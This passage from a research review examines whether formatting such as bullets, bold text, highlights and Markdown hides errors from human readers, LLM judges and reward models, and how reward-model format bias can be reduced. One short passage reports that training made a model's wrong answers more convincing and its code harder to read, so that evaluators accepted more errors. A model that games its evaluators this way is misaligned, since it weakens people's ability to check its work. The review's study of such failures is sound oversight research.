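People were more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with ordinary text, by margins that chance would not easily explain. The differences among the three displays, and all the differences in time, could be due to chance. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, which is presumably a mistake, but it also reports separate comparisons of each display with ordinary text.

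The scores in the first column are hard to interpret, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's score. A display that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores. Each student saw only one correct solution, so each group judged only about 30, too few for a useful comparison of false alarms. The second column is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a suspicious student who guessed which step contained the error would usually have guessed incorrectly.

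The graph did best, but its arrows may not be the reason. All three interactive displays also put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. Interactive text had these features but no arrows, and students using it beat those using ordinary text by 13 points at finding the faulty step, compared with 19 points for the graph. However, the colours help a reader trace where a number came from, so interactive text also shows some of the links between steps. Ordinary text was already divided into steps, so that division alone can't explain why students did better with the interactive displays.

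### Steps with reasons and steps without

The false proof about 12 can also be a plain numbered list:

> 1. 12 divides n².
> 2. 3 and 4 divide n².
> 3. 3 and 4 divide n.
> 4. 12 divides n.

It is as tidy as the structured proof, but it hides the mistake even better than the prose does. Readers have to work out that step 3 needs a rule about primes before they can see that the rule doesn't apply to 4, which isn't prime.

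Adding levels to an outline does not by itself show how its points are connected. Lamport often writes proofs more than six levels deep, and Boeing's Columbia slide had six levels. In a structured proof, the lower levels give the reasons for the step above them. On the slide, the lowest line undermined a reassuring one above it, but nothing showed the connection. In *Making Math More Rigorous*, Lamport (2022) says readers can change his style as they like, as long as they keep the hierarchy and can refer by name to assumptions and earlier results. A checklist of actions doesn't need such references because its items don't depend on one another.

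The most direct tests of the difference used language models as the readers. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, asked models to check maths solutions step by step. The models either checked each step with the whole solution up to that point in view, or first picked out the earlier steps it relied on and checked its logic against those alone. On wrong solutions to school problems, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, identified 75% of the steps with a new error using the second method, up from 61% using the first. It also wrongly flagged 11% of correct steps, up from 3%, so part of the gain came from flagging steps more readily.

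The links helped most with steps that were sound in themselves but built on an earlier mistake. The model identified 12% of these steps from the whole solution and 58% with the links. The improvement is partly automatic, because once the model has found the original mistake, a program can follow the links and flag every step that depends on it.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite whole proofs as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof, and then check the modules one at a time. On 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, this method found 66% of the errors that expert referees had reported, compared with 54% when the model checked the original text. With either method, about three-quarters of the errors the model flagged matched a referee's. The referees had reported only 24 errors, so the difference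 is about three, but the method also did better on 100 research papers with known mistakes.

In one competition proof, the author shows that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative, then treats this as proof that all the set's nonzero members have the same sign. As with Fact P, the author relies on an earlier result that is too weak to support the later step. The checker caught this by comparing that step with what the author had proved.

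Barkallah and colleagues also tried checking each step of the original competition proofs separately, without rewriting it. This did worse than the full method, whether or not the model was given the rest of the proof. The model still did better with the rewritten proof than with the original when it checked the whole proof at once, so stating the premises seems to have helped even without separate checks. Rewriting takes extra computation, but on the research-level proofs, using extra computation to repeat the ordinary check found hardly any more errors.

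There is less evidence about people. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions in the model's working. The researchers built a display of those links and interviewed 16 people to evaluate it. The participants found it helpful, but the study did not include a controlled comparison of how many errors people caught. Park (2026), in *Dependency Graphs of Mathematical Arguments*, proposes using graphs of similar links to point reviewers to doubtful steps in research papers, but has not yet tested the idea.

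An argument can also have clear links and still rest on a false premise. *Graphionale* (2026) examined 180 graphs that a model had generated to explain answers, and coders found structural faults in only five. Yet of the 60 graphs that argued for a wrong answer, 26 contained invented or incorrect evidence. The library map shows a councillor that the case depends on visitors still coming on Saturdays, but someone has to ask the visitors whether they will.

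## Whether people miss more errors in heavily formatted answers

People overlook many errors in model answers whatever the layout. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of a single question and answer. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer, and others saw a wrong one that recommended daily watering, multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, or gave a starting dose five times too high.

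People viewed a screenshot of an answer for at least 30 seconds, then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. A randomly chosen person who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than one who saw a wrong answer roughly 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many participants also saw a label or phrase about the chatbot's confidence, which was unrelated to whether the answer was right. It affected their ratings about as much as correctness did. Answers averaged 3.77 with a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 with a low one. When the researchers revealed that an answer was wrong, trust among these participants fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale, so they cared about accuracy but hadn't been able to judge it. The experiment used only three pairs of answers, and few people know the right dose of labetalol. But anyone could check the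 physics answer with simple division, and the researchers found no clear sign that people judged it better than the dose.

Readers also miss errors when everything they need to catch them is on the screen. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, and showed a list of requirements next to the assistant's answer. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one requirement, for instance by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week. All the answers were plain paragraphs of about 200 words in total. People named the broken requirement for 38% of the flawed answers. When the assistant had first asked two questions about their preferences, they named it for 30%, a difference that could be due to chance.

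These figures may be slightly too low, because people could notice a problem without mentioning it. When the researchers later explained each error, people said they had noticed 50% of the errors without the assistant's questions and 40% with the questions. But they had accepted the faulty paragraph in about a quarter of the cases they said they had noticed, so approval is a poor measure of whether someone saw the mistake, as it was with the teaching-video experts.

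### The errors readers miss most

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of error. The researchers showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and a model's step-by-step moral judgment of it, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error.

| What the researchers did to the reasoning | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.5% |
| Removed a premise or a step | 39.4% |
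| Added a contradiction | 69.0% |
| Added an invented detail | 66.3% |

Even when the reasoning was sound, people reported an error 15.5% of the time. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. Some of the missing steps may have been less serious than the contradictions, and moral judgments have no agreed answers. Still, the difference matters for the complaint about lists, because the library's case for Sunday opening and 3M's plans both had missing steps. If lists encourage writers to leave out steps, they produce the kind of error that readers are worst at noticing, even if bullets do nothing to hide it.

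### Counting the arguments

Formatting could mask an error by making it obvious to inattentive readers how many points an answer makes. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments for a compulsory final exam, either all strong or all weak. Students who thought the exam would not affect them agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam paid more attention to quality, so extra weak arguments did not persuade them.

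Readers can see how many points a bulleted answer contains before they read any of them. A hurried councillor could take the four bold labels in the library answer as four reasons to expect more visits, although only the survey is about visits. The councillor would have to read a paragraph to find out how many points it contained.

This extrapolates a long way from the experiment, which varied the number of arguments rather than their layout and measured agreement rather than error detection. In 2016, a large replication project failed to reproduce a related result about what kinds of people respond most to argument quality, but Luttrell, Petty and Xu reproduced it a year later after changing the procedure.

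A student experiment came closer to testing the idea with layout. Pospiech, in *Numbered lists, bulleted lists or paragraphs?*, showed 123 people a poster with arguments for an environmentally friendly action. A numbered list shows how many arguments there are, so Pospiech tested whether it would persuade more people than a bulleted one. Neither kind of list was more persuasive than the other or than a paragraph, though people remembered the poster better with a list. With about 40 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The poster also contained no planted error, so the result is evidence against lists being more persuasive but doesn't show whether they make mistakes harder to see.

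*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people relied more on both right and wrong answers when the model added an explanation, which fits the idea that extra support persuades people whatever its quality. But they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were reading it.

### Easy reading

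People may also check less when a text is easy to read. Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz tested this in 2008 with the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. More people noticed the mistake when the question was in a hard-to-read font, but the same font also led more people to get an ordinary question wrong. Song and Schwarz concluded that the hard-to-read font made people less likely to go with their first thought, which helps only if that thought is wrong.

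In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled many attempts to repeat a related finding, that difficult fonts help people avoid the tempting wrong answer to a trick maths problem, and found no benefit. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because solving a maths problem is different from noticing the error in the Moses question, but it makes the explanation for that result less convincing.

It is also unclear how the idea applies to bullets. A list has shorter lines and more white space, which should make it easier to read. But a list without connectives can be harder to understand, as the experiments on "because" and "but" suggest. A reader might find the clinic manager's five bullets easy to scan but struggle to see how they fit together.

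*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) found that clarity does not always make a text more credible. Its 606 participants read short encyclopedia-style texts, some from Wikipedia and some by ChatGPT. They rated ChatGPT's texts as clearer and more engaging but no more competent or trustworthy. The researchers also presented the texts as a ChatGPT conversation, a Wikipedia page or raw text, and ratings of competence, trustworthiness and clarity were almost the same in all three styles.

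This is some evidence against the view that a polished appearance makes people trust a text. But the comparison mixed appearance with reputation. If people had doubts about ChatGPT in 2023 but liked its tidy interface, the two effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so the study couldn't test whether readers miss serious errors.

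### Highlights that made wrong answers look right

The closest direct test of masking used coloured highlights instead of bullets. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them. An invented example, with bold in place of colour, shows how this works:

> **Question:** A shop has **5 boxes** of **12 pens** and sells **8 pens**. How many are left?
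>
> **Answer:** **5 boxes** of **12 pens** make 60 pens. The shop sells **8 pens**, so 60 + 8 = 68 are left.

Every highlighted number in the answer matches the question, but the answer adds the last number instead of subtracting it. Readers can use the highlights to check that the model used the right facts, but not whether it combined them correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues collected 60 correct and 60 wrong answers that models from 2024 gave to arithmetic and reading questions. They made a second copy of each answer with the same wording but without the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to see one version or the other. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each.

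| | Plain text | Highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that students accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers that students accepted | 27.8% | 45.2% |
| Difference | 51.0 points | 39.3 points |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Students caught 72% of the wrong answers in plain text but only 55% with highlights. This is masking as defined here, although the formatting was highlights rather than bullets. This was partly because highlights made students more willing to accept any answer, as in case B of the four-version test. Highlights also seem to have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as in case A, since the difference between the first two rows shrank by about 12 points.

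The second conclusion is less certain. Given about 30 students per group and how much their scores varied, the fall in the number of wrong answers caught is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 12-point change could be.

On these figures, highlights would reduce students' total mistakes only if more than about 75% of the model's answers were correct. Suppose the model gets 900 out of 1,000 answers right. Students reading plain text would wrongly reject about 191 correct answers and accept 28 wrong ones. With highlights, they would reject about 140 correct answers and accept 45 wrong ones. They would make fewer mistakes in total but accept 17 more wrong answers, which would probably be a worse result for someone checking drug doses.

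*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* reports that colour-coded highlighting helped users detect wrong information from a model. The interactive maths displays described earlier also used colour and helped students find errors. Those students had to say which step was wrong, while Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge the whole answer.

The effect of colour probably also depends on what it marks. Warren and colleagues mention a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. Those highlights showed readers where errors might be, whereas the highlights in the pens example mark the parts that are fine.

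Bold text is the chatbot formatting most like these highlights. Chatbots usually put it on labels and conclusions, which are rarely the weakest part of an argument. In the library answer, for example, it draws attention to "Demand" and away from "last Saturday". It is reasonable to expect bold text to hide some errors, but it does not mark a phrase as matching the question, as the highlights did, and those marked matches may be what reassured the students.

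No experiment described here planted the same error in answers with and without bullets, headings or bold text and counted how many people found it. The indirect evidence comes from studies of length, tone and overall style.

### Length and tone in older models

For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write twelve versions of its answers to 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, and others contained deliberate false statements, bad grammar or spelling mistakes. Each kind was written at two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga, to deal with stress.

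Raters compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives the share of comparisons the higher-rated answer should win, with ties counting as half. Based on these ratings, crowd workers would prefer the long correct answer to the long one with major errors only 59% of the time, and they would prefer the long one with major errors to the short correct one 58% of the time. Experts, who each had at least a master's degree, would choose the long correct answer over the long one with major errors 83% of the time, and the short correct answer over the long one with major errors 69% of the time.

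Raters might have noticed the coffee error but preferred more detail, so Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy alone. Crowd workers still rated short correct answers and short answers with major errors almost equally, at 963 and 955, so many seem to have missed the errors or not checked for them. The answers in the study differed in length but not in layout.

Kabir and colleagues studied the original ChatGPT under more realistic conditions. Twelve programmers compared its answers with human-written ones for questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. They overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and often liked the answers for being thorough and well written. But ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, politeness, layout and the kinds of mistake they contained, so we can't tell which of these made the errors easy to miss.

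Tone is easier to isolate than formatting. Hosking and colleagues had language models write more or less assertively, and found that raters noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers. Telling a model to sound assertive may also change what it says, but Park and colleagues largely avoided this problem by changing only words such as "might" and "definitely". They found that the odds of people reporting an error were about 39% lower with a confident tone than with a neutral one. If half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording.

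The confident tone hardly changed how much people agreed with the model or said they trusted it. A survey that asked only for these ratings would therefore have missed the effect, and could also miss an effect of bullets. But Park and colleagues' estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so people may have complained less about both without becoming worse at telling them apart.

Bold labels and short bullets may also sound confident because writers tend to drop hedges to save space. For example, "Sunday opening will probably bring in some new visitors" becomes "**Impact:** more visitors". If people then miss a mistake, the missing "probably" may be as much a cause as the bullet.

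Wen and colleagues, who found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing, also tested it on programming. After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read, and evaluators accepted more wrong ones. Hard-to-read work can hide errors too, at least from people with little time to check it.

These results come from people reading answers by models that developers have long since replaced. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones are probably harder to find, but people may also have become more suspicious with experience. A more recent experiment suggests that clarity still influences their trust. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers, one of which drew on better sources or covered more of the topic. The workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons, and some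 said they chose the other because it was clearer or easier to act on.

When the researchers added notes, many of which stated the weaker answer's faults, the number rose to 165, still not much more than half. But six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, and an answer from weaker sources is not necessarily wrong.

### Formatting and votes

There is far more evidence about which answers people prefer than about whether they miss errors. Compar:IA, a website run by the French government, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and lets them vote for one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of these votes in *What Wins a Vote?*. When an answer had more bold text than its rival by a typical margin (one standard deviation), its odds of winning were 19.0% higher, which would turn an even contest into a 54% chance of winning. The increase in odds was 9.1%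 for headings and 6.6% for lists.

When the researchers also controlled for length and vocabulary, the figure for bold fell to 11.0% and the figure for lists fell to 1.7%, which could be chance. Part of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for longer answers. Better models may also use more formatting, in which case people could be voting for quality.

The analysis did not measure whether the answers were correct, so at most it is evidence that people prefer certain formats, not that formatting hides errors. Zilinskas and colleagues say that separating a bias from real quality would take an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content the same.

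### A test with bullets

Zheng and colleagues' smart lock task would be a good starting point for an experiment on masking, because they have already written matching correct and flawed paragraphs for 18 requirements. Researchers could turn each one into bullets without changing the facts. Here is an invented answer for someone who needs the lock installed within a week:

The price includes installation, so you won't need any tools. The installer can come in two weeks, and your neighbour can use a keypad code from that day.

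The formatted version might be:

> - **Installation:** included, no tools needed
> - **Installer's next visit:** in two weeks
> - **Neighbour's access:** keypad code from that day

Bullets might make this error easier to find. A reader checking the answer against the requirements can look for the bullet about installation and compare "one week" with "two weeks". The installation time is harder to pick out of the paragraph.

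A missing condition could have the opposite result. If the lock fits only thick doors, but neither version nor the requirements mention this, readers have nothing to check the answer against. Because they expect bullets to be brief, they may also be less likely to wonder what is missing from a bullet than from a full sentence.

The researchers should therefore include both kinds of error and report them separately, because an average could show no effect if bullets helped people catch more errors of one kind but fewer of the other. If people catch 38% of the errors in prose, the researchers would need about 350 independent judgments of flawed answers in each layout, for each kind of error, to reliably detect a fall to 28%.

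## Whether model judges and reward models miss errors behind formatting

Nobody seems to have tested whether people miss more errors when the same answer is laid out differently. The test is easier to run on models, because a model can score one answer in several layouts with no memory of the error from earlier versions. Many model judges and reward models are biased towards formatting, sometimes enough to pick a wrong answer over a correct one. It is less clear whether formatting also makes them worse at detecting errors.

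### How much models favour lists and bold text

Zhang and colleagues measured the preference differently in people and in models. For people, they analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the winning answers and 31.7% of the losing ones. The winning answers were also about 32 words longer on average, so some people may have voted for the extra content.

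For models, the researchers removed the bold text from 200 answers and had each model compare the versions with and without it. They did the same for lists. A model with no preference would choose the formatted version about half the time. These are some of the results, with ties counting as half:

| Model | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
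| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases. Its preference for bold text is weaker than FsfairX's, but its preference for lists is stronger. The preference for bold text is common but not universal, since Zephyr preferred the answers without it.

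The preference for lists may be partly reasonable, because removing the markers from an answer written as a list can leave a string of short items that is harder to read.

A small amount of training data can make a reward model prefer lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing a list from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51.0% of the time. They then added pairs of otherwise identical answers in which the list always won. These pairs made up only 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, but a model trained with them chose lists 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

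The researchers used reward models like these to train Llama 3 8B, a language model that already wrote many lists. After training, it used more lists and more bold text, even when the reward model had learned from data that contained neither.

Formatting could also reverse a verdict. GPT-4 compared two answers about the length of a building's shadow and preferred the one with more careful notation. When the researchers added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one. Both answers gave the right length, so GPT-4 did not miss an error.

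### Whether people prefer the formatted version too

A reward model that chooses formatted answers is working as intended if people prefer them just as often. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) checked whether they do for lists and four other features of answers. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, the researchers used the *RATE* method of rewriting twice to make a structured and a less structured version of an answer. For example, "Exercise benefits include better heart health, stronger bones, and improved mood" became a numbered list of three items.

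Reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. The models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on only about 15% of the pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features. The paper's headline disagreement rate of about 40% is an average over all five features, so it overstates how much models and people disagree about lists.

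The models did much worse on vagueness, where they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. In one example, a vague answer about a research field had labels such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges", each followed by a general remark. The raters preferred a specific answer written in paragraphs, while the reward model scored the vague one higher. This seems to fit the complaint that layout makes thin work look thorough, but the rewriting had changed the content as well as the layout, so the labels may not have been the reason. The raters for these pairs were three of the paper's authors.

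In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) reached a different conclusion about people. Soumik and one other person read 30 pairs of answers, each with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and chose the answer in each pair that they would rather read and use. Five model judges compared the same pairs.

| | Chose Markdown | Chose prose | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
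| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Four of the five judges chose Markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. Llama's gap is the smallest of the four, but only because it often chose neither answer. It chose Markdown in 22 of the 23 pairs where it had a preference. GPT-4o chose Markdown in 16 of 28 pairs, or 57%, the same rate as people.

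Thirty pairs can't establish what people in general prefer. Soumik gives a margin of about 13 points either way, but that assumes the 60 human choices were independent, when they came from two people reading the same answers. One of them chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Soumik dropped a third volunteer, who had picked the first answer every time. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large for the margin to explain, but a different pair of readers could have raised or lowered all of the gaps.

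Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters liked structure far more than Soumik's did. The two groups saw different texts, and the choice may depend on the question. In Soumik's full set of 50 questions, most judges' preference for Markdown was strongest in mathematics, coding and factual questions, where headings and lists can help, and weakest in creative writing, where Claude had no preference. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing and, slightly, for coding.

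So a judge's preference for Markdown may be a mistake for some answers but match what people want in others. Neither study included deliberately planted errors that the formatting might hide.

### A wrong answer in Markdown against a correct one in plain text

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, does include answers with errors. For general questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o add a false statement to a correct answer, and people checked that the error was there. For mathematics and programming, they generated several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one wrong. A fourth set covers whether a model should refuse a request, which has little to do with weak reasoning.

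Each correct answer and each wrong answer comes in three styles, which makes nine pairings. The reward model passes if it gives the correct answer a higher score. Liu and colleagues group the pairings by whether style helps or hinders:

| | Wrong answer, concise | Wrong answer, detailed plain text | Wrong answer, detailed Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
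| **Correct answer, detailed plain text** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer, detailed Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A model that simply favours longer or more formatted answers will pick the correct answer in the Easy pairings and the wrong one in the Hard pairings.

An invented example shows a Hard pairing. A recipe for four people needs 300 g of rice, and someone asks how much six people need. A correct answer in plain text is "450 g, because the recipe allows 75 g each." A wrong answer in Markdown is:

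> **Rice for six people**
>
> - **Amount per person:** 300 ÷ 4 = 75 g
> - **Number of people:** 6
> - **Total:** 75 × 6 = 400 g

Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models in 2024, chose the correct answer in 46.6% of the Hard pairings, slightly worse than guessing. It averaged 70.1% over all nine pairings, which implies that it averaged about 82% on the Easy and Normal ones. Nemotron-340B-Reward, a far larger model, averaged 69.5% overall.

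These scores are two years old, and newer reward models may do much better. Researchers still test new methods on the benchmark, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) and *RightDiff* (2026), so developers have had time and reason to improve their models.

A low Hard score also has two possible causes, which these invented scores illustrate:

| Invented scores | Plain, correct | Plain, wrong | Markdown, correct | Markdown, wrong |
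|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

Both models score the wrong Markdown answer higher than the correct plain-text one. Model A deducts a full point for the error in either format, so its scores show only a preference for Markdown. Model B deducts a full point in plain text but only 0.1 in Markdown, so the formatting masks the error.

Researchers could tell these models apart using pairs already in RM-Bench. They would compare how often a reward model picks the correct answer when both answers are in Markdown and when both are in detailed plain text. A model like B would do worse with Markdown. The Normal score averages these two pairings with the concise one, so researchers would need to report each pairing separately to show the difference.

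Length also complicates the Hard score. Two of its three pairings compare a concise correct answer with a much longer wrong one. The third compares Markdown with equally detailed plain text, but the Markdown answers are still somewhat longer.

Liu and colleagues' example involves only length. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but barely lowered the score, to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, got 4.66. Because the model barely penalized the error in the short version, the extra words had almost no penalty to mask.

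### Rearranging the rows of a table

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, 2026) tested whether layout affects which errors a model finds. They gave three models a data table and a question about it, and asked which rows contained errors that could change the answer. They then reordered the rows without changing the data or the correct answer.

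The faulty rows were far apart in the "wide" versions and close together in the "compact" ones. The share of tables in which a model found every faulty row was 16.2 percentage points lower for the wide versions with Qwen Plus, 9.6 with MiniMax-M2.5 and 7.9 with GPT-5 Mini. The models also did better when the faulty rows were near the bottom of the table. GPT-5 Mini found them all in 60.6% of those tables, compared with 43.9% when they were near the top.

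"Wide" refers to the distance between faulty rows, not the shape of the table. The experiment shows that reordering the same content can change what a model detects. It doesn't show that tables hide errors better than paragraphs do, because none of the versions was in prose. Order may matter for lists, because the fact that undermines a conclusion can be several items above it, as "last Saturday" is in the library answer. But a paragraph can separate the two just as widely.

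When the researchers marked the faulty values for the models, the answers improved little, if at all. Among models that could run code, accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher when the researchers corrected the values or removed rows they couldn't repair than when they only marked the errors. A judge that notices an error may likewise fail to work out how it affects the answer.

### Telling a judge to check

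Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, review them. Anyone can download these models, and neither is recent. Most of the errors contradicted something else in the paper. For example, an abstract might claim that a method was 2.5 times faster when the results showed 2.25 times.

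The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and claims about figures against the images. The *BMJ*'s human reviewers found about three in ten, though in different papers with different errors.

The models did best when a single sentence was enough to reveal the error. Pixtral caught about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The models did worse on contradictions between two parts of a paper. Qwen caught between 1% and 3% of the altered numbers, and neither model caught any of the reversed trends under the ordinary prompt.

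Alharbi ran the reviews with and without the papers' figures, but didn't vary the layout of the text. With the figures, both models gave higher scores and found fewer errors. Under the ordinary prompt, Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. We would expect this if a more impressive presentation hid errors, but the models may also have found fewer because the figures gave them more to read. When Alharbi told the models to check, Pixtral found 25% of the errors with or without the figures.

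The instruction nearly doubled detection, which suggests that the models had been missing some errors because they weren't looking for them. A judge asked only which answer is better can go by general impressions. However, the models still missed 78% of the errors when told to check, and the detection rate doesn't show how many false alarms came with the extra detections.

Soumik tested a more general instruction, telling judges to analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict. The test used 200 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and the other had some superficial appeal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better answer in 74% of the pairs with a minimal prompt and 87% with the step-by-step one. GPT-4o and Llama gained three or four points, which is small enough to be chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't improve.

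The same instruction weakened some judges' preference for Markdown, which Soumik measures as the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. This difference fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both still strongly preferred Markdown.

Claude's agreement with human votes rose from 58.0% to 69.5% with a longer prompt that added a scoring guide and had it compare each pair in both orders. But Claude's preference for Markdown also rose slightly, to 0.73. Developers who check a judge only by its agreement with people could therefore wrongly conclude that they had fixed its format bias.

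An instruction to a model judge probably works best when it names the comparison to make. For the library answer, "check the reasoning" is vague, whereas "for each conclusion, name the item that supports it and the people that item describes" would direct the judge to the survey of Saturday visitors. But the person writing that instruction has to know beforehand what kind of gap to expect.

There is also some evidence against the idea that models give structured material more weight than prose. In many of Alharbi's papers, the false number was in a sentence and the correct one was in a table, yet Qwen almost never flagged the error. It may have relied on the sentence over the table, or it may never have compared them.

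### Training remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to delete formatted answers from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either answer had bold text or a list, the reward model's preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 52.5%. But this removed 57% of the pairs, and the model's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety questions.

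They got better results by training the reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format, that together predict which answer people chose. Training penalizes the quality score for rising and falling with the number of bold words or list items, which pushes that part of the preference into the format score. Developers can then discard the format score. This method reduced the preferences for bold text and lists to 50.5% and 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other tests.

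This method needs a number to represent each kind of formatting, and it detects only straight-line relationships. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with five bullets than to answers with none or ten, its scores may have almost no overall correlation with the number of bullets, so the penalty would miss the preference. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a second network to predict an answer pair's formatting from the reward model's internal state, then training the reward model to make that prediction harder. This makes training more complicated and adds another network to keep accurate.

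Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training pairs in which a structured version of a rejected answer was also rejected. The reward models then chose structured answers about ten percentage points less often. But their choices about structure had already matched people's well, and disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, a change that could be chance. The same approach cut disagreement about vague answers by about 23 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Training reward models to penalize vague answers therefore seems more useful than training them to penalize lists.

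Developers can also change a reward model without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write 500 answers in two versions with the same wording, one with Markdown and one without. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into many small features, to find the ten that responded most consistently to Markdown. Switching these off raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairings by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

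Removing a bonus for Markdown would not have helped the models much if they had been unable to tell correct from incorrect answers in Markdown. The gain therefore suggests that some of the failures were like Model A's, though switching off the features could also have helped the models detect errors that the formatting had masked. Comparing accuracy before and after the change on pairs where both answers use Markdown would help to distinguish these explanations. The method also requires a suitable autoencoder, which developers would have to train if nobody has published one for their model.

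Remedies for formatting bias can make a model worse at choosing correct answers that are also well presented. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) found that existing methods raised scores on the Hard pairings but consistently lowered them on the Easy ones. Some of this loss is harmless, because a model that favours formatting gets some Easy pairs right for the wrong reason. But if careful answers tend to be well formatted in everyday use, a model that ignores formatting loses a useful clue, and one that has learned to penalise it will reject good answers.

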